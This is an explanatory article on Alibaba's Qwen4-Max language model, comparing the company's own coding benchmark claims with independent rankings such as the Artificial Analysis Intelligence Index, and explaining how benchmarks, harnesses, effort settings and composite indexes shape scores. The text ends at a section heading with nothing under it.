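# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's benchmark results and the independent rankings

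## The model, its rivals and the kinds of test

Qwen4-Max is a large language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Alibaba launched the model in November 2026, saying it scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Qwen4-Max 43 on its Intelligence Index, below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

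These statements conflict less than they seem to. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Alibaba's claim was about coding benchmarks, while the Intelligence Index averages several benchmarks, not all of them about code. Alibaba's claim also concerned Claude 5.1, whereas Claude 5.2 tops the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are harder to reconcile, because it ranks below Qwen4-Max in one comparison and above it in the other.

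### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Developers reach it through QwenCloud, Alibaba's paid online service, and other users through the company's apps. It reads text, images and video. Its context window, the most it can take in with a single request, is one million tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and companies bill by the token.

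*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but activates only 71 billion, about 3%, at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, many of the parameters are in separate blocks called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few blocks for each token. The other blocks stay idle for that token, so the model needs far less computation than its total size suggests.

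Qwen4-Max does not have open weights, which would let anyone download its parameters and run them. Top-tier Qwen models had closed weights from late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The exception was the immediate predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). Qwen4-Max therefore looks like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice, and the contrast Stan (2026) draws with previous Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* is only partly right. Alibaba says that smaller Qwen4 models will follow as open source. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed Korean summary of Alibaba's launch post, found no sizes or dates for them, and no Qwen4 weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 17 November.

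Closed weights make Qwen4-Max's scores harder to check, because testers cannot run a private copy of the model. They have to send every task to a service that Alibaba or a partner controls, and trust that the model behind it stays the same from week to week.

### The rivals' names

Anthropic sells its Claude models in several lines, each with its own version numbers. Fable is the line for the hardest technical work. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Opus is a separate line, at version 5.5 in November 2026, with Sonnet 5.5 below it. Opus 5.5 is therefore not a later version of Fable 5.2.

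Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at a lower price than its predecessors in the 5.1 generation (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That was a week before Alibaba's announcement, so the Claude model in the headline claim was already out of date. This need not be dishonest, since a week is a short time to rerun a large set of tests. But a reader who takes "beats Claude Fable" to mean the current Fable has the wrong model in mind.

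Fable 5.1 was not clearly Anthropic's strongest model even before that, so a model that beats it may still trail Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 58 and Fable 5.1 at 53 on the version of its index then in use.

The word after the number in an OpenAI model's name identifies its line. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version of GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.1 Sol belongs to a different line and is not a step between them. Willison puts GPT-6.1 Sol's price at half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Park lists GPT-6 Astra as the OpenAI model in Alibaba's launch comparison, while independent rankings from November also include GPT-6.2 Astra.

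The labels are especially confusing for the Kimi models, which are made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Stan reports that Alibaba claimed a win over "Kimi K3.1 Pro" but then quotes a chart score for "Kimi K3.1". Park also uses both names. A reader could wonder whether Alibaba beat one Kimi model and lost to another.

The "K3.1" that Alibaba tested is almost certainly K3.1 Pro, because there was no model called simply K3.1. On its Kimi site, Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro in October as "the first model in our new K3.1 series". The only other K3.1 product at launch was K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which runs two to three times as fast. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that a Flash version was still in development.

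The scores loosely fit this reading. According to Stan, Alibaba's chart lists Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Moonshot reported 65.7 for K3.1 Pro on the Kimi site. The closeness of these scores is weak evidence, because the two companies' scores for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark differ by nearly seven points (59.6 from Alibaba, 66.4 from Moonshot), even though that model's identity is not in doubt.

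Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are different models. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on tasks, with rewards for good results. The size stayed at 2.8 trillion parameters, but the score on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from about 44 for K3 to about 55 for K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu. Moonshot has also published the weights of K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November, so testers can run that model themselves, which they cannot do with Qwen4-Max.

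### Three kinds of evidence

Alibaba's coding scores are vendor results because the company that made the model published them. An independent result comes from an organisation that did not make the model. The distinction is about who ran the test and does not settle who is right. Rivals' scores in a launch chart fall in between, since Alibaba did not make Claude Opus 5.5 but was selling a competing model. The headline claim is easy to misattribute. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, credits it to Anthropic in the subheading and, correctly, to Alibaba in the text.

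The simplest kind of result is a pass rate on a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 software bugs, and a program checks whether each repair works. A model that fixes 120 has a pass rate of 60%. The pass rate also depends on the scoring rule. If the tester allows three tries at each bug and counts any success, the same model might fix 140 and score 70%.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model when it returns nothing. According to *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot AI's model card (a technical summary) for an earlier Kimi, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave no output about 10% of the time, even after three retries. Moonshot counted those cases as wrong answers and warned that the resulting scores probably understated GPT-5.2's ability.

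A composite index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. The weights are shares that add up to 100%, and whoever runs the index chooses them. Take two invented models:

| | Coding | Science | Factual recall | Index, equal weights | Index, coding at 50% and the others at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 56.25 |

Model A scores 20 points higher on coding but still loses under equal weights because it does badly on factual recall. If coding gets half the weight, Model A wins narrowly. A model that is strong at coding can therefore have a middling index score, so a middling index score isn't evidence against a claim about coding. For someone who wants a model only for coding, the separate scores are more useful than the average.

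Indexes also change over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, as Willison noted, and 46 in November, after the firm introduced a new version of the index. Qwen4-Max's score of 43 comes from the new version, so it can be compared only with other scores from that version.

A pairwise rating comes from choices between answers. People send a request, see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, and a statistical method turns many such choices into one number per model. A common method uses a scale from chess, on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

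share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's rating minus B's

If voters prefer A to B in 64 of 100 comparisons, the formula puts A about 100 points ahead. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, A is about 200 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every model would not change the predictions.

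A pairwise rating measures voters' preferences, which depend on what they can see. Someone who asks for a web page will notice the layout but may never find a button that doesn't work. A benchmark scored by pass rate would detect the broken button if it included a check for it, but would miss the layout. So a model can do well with voters and poorly on fixed tests, or the reverse, even when both measurements are correct.

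### What can move a score

Many of the benchmarks in this dispute test a coding agent, which is a model that works on a software task over many steps, running commands and editing files. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, feeds it the task and limits its time or steps. A model that needs 40 minutes for a repair would therefore pass in a harness with a one-hour limit but fail in one with a 30-minute limit.

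Harnesses can differ even within one company's results. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI ran an older version of Terminal-Bench with the benchmark's default harness, Terminus-2, and turned off the model's extended reasoning because its method of managing long contexts did not work with Terminus-2. For SWE-Bench, another family of coding benchmarks, Moonshot used its own software. Moonshot disclosed these choices, but when a company does not name its harness, outsiders have little chance of reproducing the score.

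Most new models also have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before and while it acts. Typical names are low, high, xhigh and max, but they vary between companies. Willison, who tests new models by asking each to draw a pelican on a bicycle, ran Kimi K3.1 Pro at all three of its levels, which are low, medium and max. It has no "high" to compare with another model's "high". Comparing models at their top settings is a reasonable workaround, but those settings can differ greatly in how many tokens they use.

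The cost per task is the average amount spent on tokens when a model attempts one benchmark task. A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task if it uses more of them. For example, a model that charges $4 per million tokens and uses 500,000 on a task costs $2, while one that charges $10 per million but uses only 100,000 costs $1.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect than any of these settings. If a benchmark takes its bugs from public software projects, the fixes are probably on the web, and a company that trains on web pages may collect them without noticing. The model can then reproduce a fix it has already seen, so its pass rate is a poor measure of how it would handle a new bug.

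Testers usually use a private test set, keeping the tasks or answers unpublished so that companies can't train on them. This works less well when a model's weights are closed. To test Qwen4-Max, testers have to send the tasks to outside servers and can withhold only the answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are published, so testers can run the model on their own machines and keep the tasks private too.

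## What Alibaba reported

Most readers learned of Alibaba's claim to have beaten Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Bloomberg, whose reporter Luz Ding wrote on 16 November that Qwen4-Max had "scored near the top of coding benchmarks". That sentence, as Deccan Chronicle reprinted it, includes no benchmark names or scores. The Qwen team's launch post, "Qwen4-Max: Your New Teammate Has Arrived", has the results. They are more mixed than the headline, and the launch chart omits Fable 5.1.

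### The 16 benchmarks

Park counted 16 benchmarks in the post. Qwen4-Max came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 came first on each of the other twelve. The launch chart also included GPT-6.1 Sol, which by this count came first on none.

Four first places out of 16 is a respectable result, since five equally good models would average about three each. But the count is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether a model came second or last on the other twelve benchmarks. It also doesn't show how many of the four wins support a claim about coding, because it combines coding with other kinds of work.

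These are the main scores that circulated after the launch, together with the older Qwen models' scores on DeepSWE v1.1:

| Benchmark | Qwen4-Max | Earlier Qwen models | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 75.7 | Qwen3.8-Max 56.6; Qwen3.7-Max 21.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 48.5 | — | Kimi K3.1 67.2; Claude Opus 5.5 59.6 |
| Work360 (professional work) | 52.69 | Qwen3.8-Max 47.74 | — |

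Stan took the rivals' scores from FourWeekMBA, a business analysis site, which had taken them from Alibaba's charts. Scores with a decimal place were probably printed on the charts, so a large misreading is unlikely.

### DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

DeepSWE v1.1 is a coding test. The "SWE" presumably stands for software engineering, as it does in SWE-Bench, which gives a coding agent a copy of a real software project and a written description of a problem. The agent has to find and change the relevant files, and the task counts as solved only if the changed program passes automatic checks that the agent hasn't seen. If DeepSWE works similarly, a score of 75.7 means that Qwen4-Max solved about three-quarters of the tasks.

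Terminal-Bench tests how well an AI agent works at a command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. In the benchmark's best-known versions, each task gives the agent an isolated computing environment and a goal, such as compiling a program or setting up a server. The agent types a command, reads the output and decides what to type next. When it stops, a script checks the state of the environment. Much of this kind of work is closer to system administration than to writing programs, though Deutscher calls version 4.0 a suite of coding challenges.

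Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max scored 1.5 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a small lead that may be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 11.1 points lower than Opus 5.5 and 18.7 points lower than Kimi K3.1.

The headline can't mean that Qwen4-Max beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks in general, because Alibaba's own chart shows Kimi far ahead on Terminal-Bench. The claim could still be true of other tests, such as DeepSWE, but Stan's account includes no DeepSWE score for Kimi. It includes none for GPT-6 Astra either, so it's unclear whether DeepSWE is one of Qwen4-Max's four first places.

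The Terminal-Bench result is easier to believe than the DeepSWE result. Alibaba had no reason to understate its own model's score on Terminal-Bench, and the gap is wide. The DeepSWE lead is narrow and favors Alibaba, which published it.

Both results can be right because the tests require partly different skills. Repairing a software project mostly requires understanding code that somebody else wrote. Command-line work depends more on noticing that a command has failed and recovering from it, often several times in a row. DeepSWE is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants an agent to fix bugs, and Terminal-Bench to one who wants it to install, configure and run software.

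Neither Stan nor Deutscher names the harness behind these scores, gives the effort setting, or says whether Alibaba tested the rivals itself or copied their scores from elsewhere. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, compares token use on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at two effort settings, xhigh and high, so Alibaba apparently ran the test at both. It is unclear which setting produced the 48.5.

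Alibaba's Terminal-Bench scores for rival models differ from Moonshot's, so Alibaba didn't simply copy them. Its score for Kimi is slightly higher than Moonshot's, which counts against the idea that Alibaba handicapped Kimi to make its own model look better. Its score for Opus 5.5 is much lower than Moonshot's, which is harder to interpret without knowing the settings.

### Gains over earlier Qwen models

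Alibaba has a stronger case when it compares Qwen4-Max with its own earlier models. On DeepSWE v1.1, Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6, Qwen3.8-Max 56.6 and Qwen4-Max 75.7. If the scores are pass rates, the failure rate fell from 78.4% to 43.4% and then to 24.3%, so each new model failed 44% to 45% fewer tasks than the one before. The gain in points shrank from 35 to 19, but a model that already solves most of the tasks has less room to improve.

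It isn't clear which version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6. Alibaba launched the model in August and updated it on 3 September after extra post-training on coding and office work (杨, 2026, *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max，前端编程能力领先Kimi K3*). If the August version scored 56.6, part of the 19-point gain may have already come from the September update.

Qwen4-Max seems to have improved less on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on DeepSWE. The headline of *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d'IA de base* (2026), on the French programming site Developpez.com, gives the new model's score as 28% higher but doesn't name the baseline. The baseline is most likely Qwen3.8-Max, because Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 both scored higher than Qwen4-Max. That would put the older model's score at about 38. Qwen4-Max would then have failed about 17% fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than its predecessor, compared with 44% fewer on DeepSWE.

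Qwen4-Max used far fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 48% fewer at xhigh effort and 49% fewer at high, according to 杨. A model can save tokens by giving up early, but that would normally lower its score, and Qwen4-Max's score apparently rose.

Alibaba also tested Qwen4-Max-Base, the model as it stood before post-training. A base model is poor at following instructions, so companies often measure how well it predicts text instead. Alibaba used bits per byte:

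bits per byte = −(1/N) × log₂ P

Here N is the length of the text in bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one byte) and P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A model that predicts the text better assigns it a higher probability and so gets a lower score. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair, because models split text into tokens differently.

Park reports that on Alibaba's in-house set of knowledge texts, the score fell 13%, from 0.560 bits per byte for Qwen3.8-Max-Base to 0.486 for Qwen4-Max-Base. For a typical passage of 1,000 bytes, the difference is 74 bits, which means that the new model assigns the passage a probability about 2⁷⁴ times as high. Park puts the drops across all four areas (knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics) at roughly 5% to 13%. The new model also has fewer active parameters, 71 billion compared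 with 95 billion for the old one.

This is decent evidence that Qwen4-Max improved before any post-training on benchmark-like tasks, though Alibaba chose the test texts. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because Alibaba redesigned the architecture but may also have trained on more text. Park points out that the published training curve shows progress only as a percentage of the run, so the amount of training text is unknown.

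Qwen4-Max-Base also had the lowest score of the five models in the chart. One of the five, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a poor comparison for a base model because its post-training has probably pushed it towards a particular style of answer and made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

The chart labels the rival "Kimi-K3.1-Pro", which makes it more likely that the "Kimi K3.1" in the coding results is the same model.

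### Where the comparison with Fable 5.1 came from

The launch chart, as reported, compares Qwen4-Max with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1, but not with Fable 5.1, so Bloomberg's claim about Fable 5.1 must come from elsewhere. Plausible sources are a different table from Alibaba, a statement to the press, or a ranking by Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers.

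Arena's web-development ranking fits best. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts Qwen4-Max sixth with 1750 points, directly behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The ranking is about coding, and sixth place could count as "near the top".

When Alibaba updated Qwen3.8-Max in September, DoNews reported that the model led Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 at front-end programming, which means building the part of a website or app that users see. That lead came from the same Arena ranking, where the updated model had 1691 points. The November claim likewise puts Alibaba's model ahead of a Claude model and a Kimi model.

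Some details fit less well. Bloomberg wrote of "benchmarks" in the plural, and Stan describes the scores behind the claim as Alibaba's own, whereas Arena's ratings come from outside voters. It is also unclear whether Alibaba had the Arena result in time for the launch. 一水 published the score on 17 November, a day after Bloomberg's report, though Arena could have collected votes during the preview that began on 11 November.

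A separate table would explain the plural. Companies often publish fuller results on a product page or send them to journalists, and such a table could include Fable 5.1 even though the launch chart omits it. The claim would then also be a vendor result, as Stan assumes.

Alibaba could also have made the comparison to the press without publishing any scores. It did something similar in July, when it described Qwen3.8-Max as "second only to Fable 5". According to the full headline of Hsiao (2026), *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'*, the company had no benchmarks to prove it.

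It isn't clear from the public record which of these is right. If the claim rests on Arena, outsiders produced the result, but it shows only that voters tended to prefer Qwen4-Max's web pages. If it rests on an unpublished table, it may cover a wider range of coding work, but nobody outside Alibaba can check the tests or the settings. Until Alibaba names the benchmarks, the claimed win over Fable 5.1 is harder to assess than the DeepSWE result, which has a named test and two scores.

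### Work360

Alibaba devoted much of the launch to professional work rather than coding, and built its own test of such work, Work360. 杨's launch report calls Work360 an industry benchmark but says the Qwen team developed it. The test sorts professional tasks into 26 fields, 182 subfields and 721 specialisms. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, about 10% higher than Qwen3.8-Max's 47.74.

Those categories show how widely the test ranges, but 杨 doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading method. The grading method matters because, although a program can check whether a bug fix works, a person or another model has to judge a legal review or a piece of financial research. Judges can favour longer answers or a familiar style, and a company that builds both the model and the test may train the model towards the qualities its judges reward.

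The reported scores also cover only Alibaba's own models, so they can't be used to compare Qwen4-Max with Claude, GPT or Kimi at professional work. They do support the claim that Qwen4-Max improved on its predecessor at tasks Alibaba considers important.

On Work360, the cost per task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. At Qwen4-Max's price of $1.50 per million input tokens, $1.67 would pay for about 1.1 million tokens of new input. The tasks are evidently long and involve many steps.

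The cost fell slightly less in yuan, from 26.58 to 11.16, or 58%. The difference probably comes from Alibaba's price lists. The old model's costs in the two currencies imply an exchange rate of 6.0 yuan to the dollar, and the new model's imply about 6.7. Alibaba seems to have charged less in yuan than in dollars for the old model, which made the yuan cut smaller. The "more than 60%" in the DoNews headline is therefore right for customers who pay in dollars but not for those who pay in yuan.

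Part of the saving comes from lower token use. On Work360, Qwen4-Max used about 24% fewer tokens than its predecessor at xhigh effort and 35% fewer at high. 杨 describes these as savings at equal performance, although the new model's reported score was about five points higher. 一水 mentions the cost reduction together with the high setting. If the dollar figures also come from that setting, the 35% cut in tokens alone would have lowered the cost from $4.43 to about $2.88. Reaching $1.67 would also require a 42% cut in the average price per token.

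Alibaba cut its prices. Park puts the reduction at 25% for ordinary input and 70% for cached input, which is text the service has processed in an earlier request. Cached input makes up much of an agent's bill because at each step the agent resends its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier commands. Someone who asks short, unrelated questions sends little repeated text and would save less than the Work360 figures suggest.

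The new architecture gives Alibaba some room to lower prices. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. In Qwen4-Max, three of every four layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The fourth runs a quick search for relevant blocks of text and applies attention only to those. Park found the same three-to-one pattern in Qwen3.8-Max, so the new part is the selective search in the fourth layer. This search and the smaller number of active parameters should make long tasks cheaper to run. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut reflects lower costs and how much is a decision to charge less.

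Besides the scores, Alibaba presented demonstrations in 3D modelling, game development, manufacturing, finance, law and intensive care. In the most specific one, programming the machining of a car part took 24 minutes of human work instead of about 475, which would be a 95% reduction in labour. For a manufacturer, this is more meaningful than a benchmark score, but it is a single example that Alibaba selected, and it measures human time rather than total time. A factory would also need to know how often the programs fail and how long an engineer spends checking them.

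## Scores on the Artificial Analysis and Vals indexes

Two organisations outside Alibaba gave Qwen4-Max an overall score at its launch, and they ranked it differently against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max is three points behind Kimi on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It is slightly ahead on the Vals Index, run by the testing company Vals AI, with 63.20% to Kimi's 62.52%.

### How the Artificial Analysis index is built

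Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October 2026. It combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups. The weights and numbers of attempts below come from Artificial Analysis's published methodology. The best scores are those Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the launch, before Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen4-Max came out.

| Group | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Best score in October |
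|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 × 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
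| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, net score of 48 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Artificial Analysis averages the results when a test involves several attempts at each task. A model that solves a task once in three tries gets a third of the credit, so extra attempts make the score steadier but don't raise it.

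The total is the average of the four group scores. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, calculated Mistral Large 4's group scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The average doesn't always match the official total this closely, because Artificial Analysis rounds its published figures and holds one of its inputs fixed while the public version of that input changes.

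FrontierCode 2.0 matters most for Alibaba's claim. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built it with maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Each task requires a change to a real project, and the grading is meant to show whether a maintainer would accept the result. Tests hidden from the agent check whether the code works, and another language model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the change against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good change. Some checks are "blocking", and an attempt that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that it meets.

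An attempt scores zero if the agent breaks an older feature covered by a blocking check, even if it fixes the bug and the rest of its work is excellent. It also scores zero if a scanner flags the agent for looking up the solution. These rules help explain why the best model scores only 46%.

In the runs that count towards the index, the tests and GPT-6 Luna score the changes, so the result is an estimate of what maintainers would accept. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) instead describes the maintainers as doing the scoring.

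Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Alibaba also used, has 66 tasks in this version, covering software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, and up to 500 steps. A task counts as solved only if all its tests pass.

In the knowledge-work group, AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks. The agent gets files such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages, and has to produce finished documents without using the internet. AutomationBench-AA consists of office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A model that completes nine of ten objectives gets 90% for the task, or zero if it also does something the task forbids.

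GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents. Each task has about 13 criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about half of the tasks.

The science group also involves a good deal of programming. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the agent carries out research tasks at a command line. In CritPt, the model can write and run Python code to solve research-level physics problems. Seven leading models solved 30 of CritPt's 70 problems on every attempt, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40.

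HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and models answer it without tools. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions. The share of correct answers determines 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Two hypothetical models that each answer 40% of the questions correctly would both earn 4 index points for those answers. If one guesses wrongly on half of the remaining questions, it earns another 2.5 points, for a total of 6.5. If the other guesses wrongly on only a tenth of them, it earns another 4.5, for a total of 8.5. This two-point difference has nothing to do with coding, and it equals most of the gap between Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

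Five of the tests have private tasks or answers: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Together they carry 60% of the weight, which reduces the risk of contamination. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is public.

The index is mostly in English and mostly text, though some tests include images for models that accept them. Qwen4-Max's score does not reflect its Chinese or its ability to process video.

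### Putting an Elo rating on the common scale

Eight of the nine evaluations produce percentages, which are easy to average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a pairwise rating on the chess scale, and 1812 can't go into an average with 46%. Artificial Analysis converts it with this formula:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 converts to 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to its index total at a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of an older model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1000, which converts to 0.25 and adds 3.75 points. Between ratings of 500 and 2500, every extra 100 rating points adds 0.75 index points.

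The rating combines three comparisons between models' work. For two of them, a language model picks which of two submissions for the same task has the better analysis or the more professional presentation. For the third, Artificial Analysis converts rubric results into synthetic head-to-head matches so that they fit the same scale.

Judges make mistakes, and the statistical method, known as Crowd-BT, allows for this. In its standard form:

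chance that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance, according to the ratings, that A's work is better, and q is the judge's reliability. If A is 100 rating points ahead, p is about 64%, and a judge with a reliability of 90% would pick A about 61% of the time. Without the correction, unreliable judges would make the models look closer together than they are.

The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using several judges reduces the risk of bias towards a judge's own model family, but the panel includes no Qwen or Kimi models. Any remaining bias would lower both Chinese models' scores relative to those of the American models. It shouldn't much affect the comparison between Qwen4-Max and Kimi.

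Artificial Analysis fixes a model's AA-Briefcase contribution when it adds the model to the index. Otherwise, every new model could shift the older models' totals, because pairwise ratings depend on the whole set of comparisons.

Version 5.0.1 followed in November and changed very little. CritPt had made its grading more robust, so Artificial Analysis regraded all models on that test. The weights stayed the same. CritPt counts for 10% of the index, so a five-point change in a model's CritPt score would change its overall score by half a point. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points both before and after.

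### Where Qwen4-Max gains and loses points

*Qwen4-Max: Alibabas KI-Modell billiger, doch nicht an der Spitze* (Schock, 2026), a German report based partly on the technology site heise, lists totals of 34 for Qwen3.8-Max, 43 for Qwen4-Max, 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qwen4-Max scores much closer to Kimi than to the leading American models.

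The nine-point gain over Qwen3.8-Max independently supports Alibaba's claim of a large improvement. The baseline is the September version, which Artificial Analysis covers in *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, so Alibaba's extra training that month can't account for any of the nine points.

Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary, and Vals AI lists the August version's weights as private. Both entries conflict with *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which reports that Alibaba released the weights. If the testers are right, Qwen4-Max's closed weights continue Alibaba's practice rather than revive it.

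Schock gives a component score for only one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Qwen4-Max got 48% on it, close to Alibaba's own figure. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives Kimi's score as 67.2%. The test has 66 tasks with three attempts at each, so Kimi succeeded in 133 of 198 attempts and Qwen4-Max in about 95.

The contribution to the gap between the two totals is the difference in scores times the weight:

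(67.2 − 48) × 0.10 ≈ 1.9 index points

Terminal-Bench therefore accounts for 1.9 of the three points between the models. Because the totals are rounded, the true gap could be from about two to about four points, and the test's share of it from about half to nearly all. The models nearly tie on average across the other eight evaluations, with Kimi at about 43.7% and Qwen4-Max at about 42.4%.

Alibaba's chart had already shown Kimi well ahead on Terminal-Bench, but that test has less weight in the coding group than FrontierCode. FrontierCode is also more like DeepSWE, where Alibaba reported a narrow lead over Claude Opus 5.5, since both tests apparently involve changing existing software projects.

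Kimi leads one of the index's two coding tests but is much weaker on the other, FrontierCode. 杨 gives its FrontierCode score as 25.5%, just behind Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, at 28%. Claude Opus 5.5 is about 20 points ahead of Kimi, at 46%.

Qwen4-Max would need about 38% on FrontierCode to match Kimi across the coding group. The known totals limit what else could be true at each possible score:

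| | FrontierCode | Coding group score | Index points from the seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 42 | 35.5 |
| Qwen4-Max, if level with Kimi outside coding | 18% | 30 | 35.5 |
| Qwen4-Max, if level with Kimi on FrontierCode | 25.5% | 34.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen4-Max, if level with Kimi on coding overall | 38% | 42 | 32.5 |
| Qwen4-Max, if level with Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode | 46% | 47 | 31.3 |

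These figures are calculated rather than measured, and rounding in the totals could shift the 18% by several points either way. If Qwen4-Max were as good as Opus 5.5 at this kind of work, as the DeepSWE result suggests, it would have to trail Kimi by about four index points outside coding. That is possible, but it would make Qwen4-Max unusually lopsided. If the two models are roughly level outside coding, Kimi is the better coder on both tests.

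Artificial Analysis charts FrontierCode results on its model pages, and that figure is a better check on Alibaba's claim than the total. A score near 40% would support the claim better than anything in Alibaba's launch chart, because the tasks are private and Alibaba didn't run the test. A score in the low twenties would suggest that the DeepSWE result doesn't carry over to a stricter test.

### The gap to the American models

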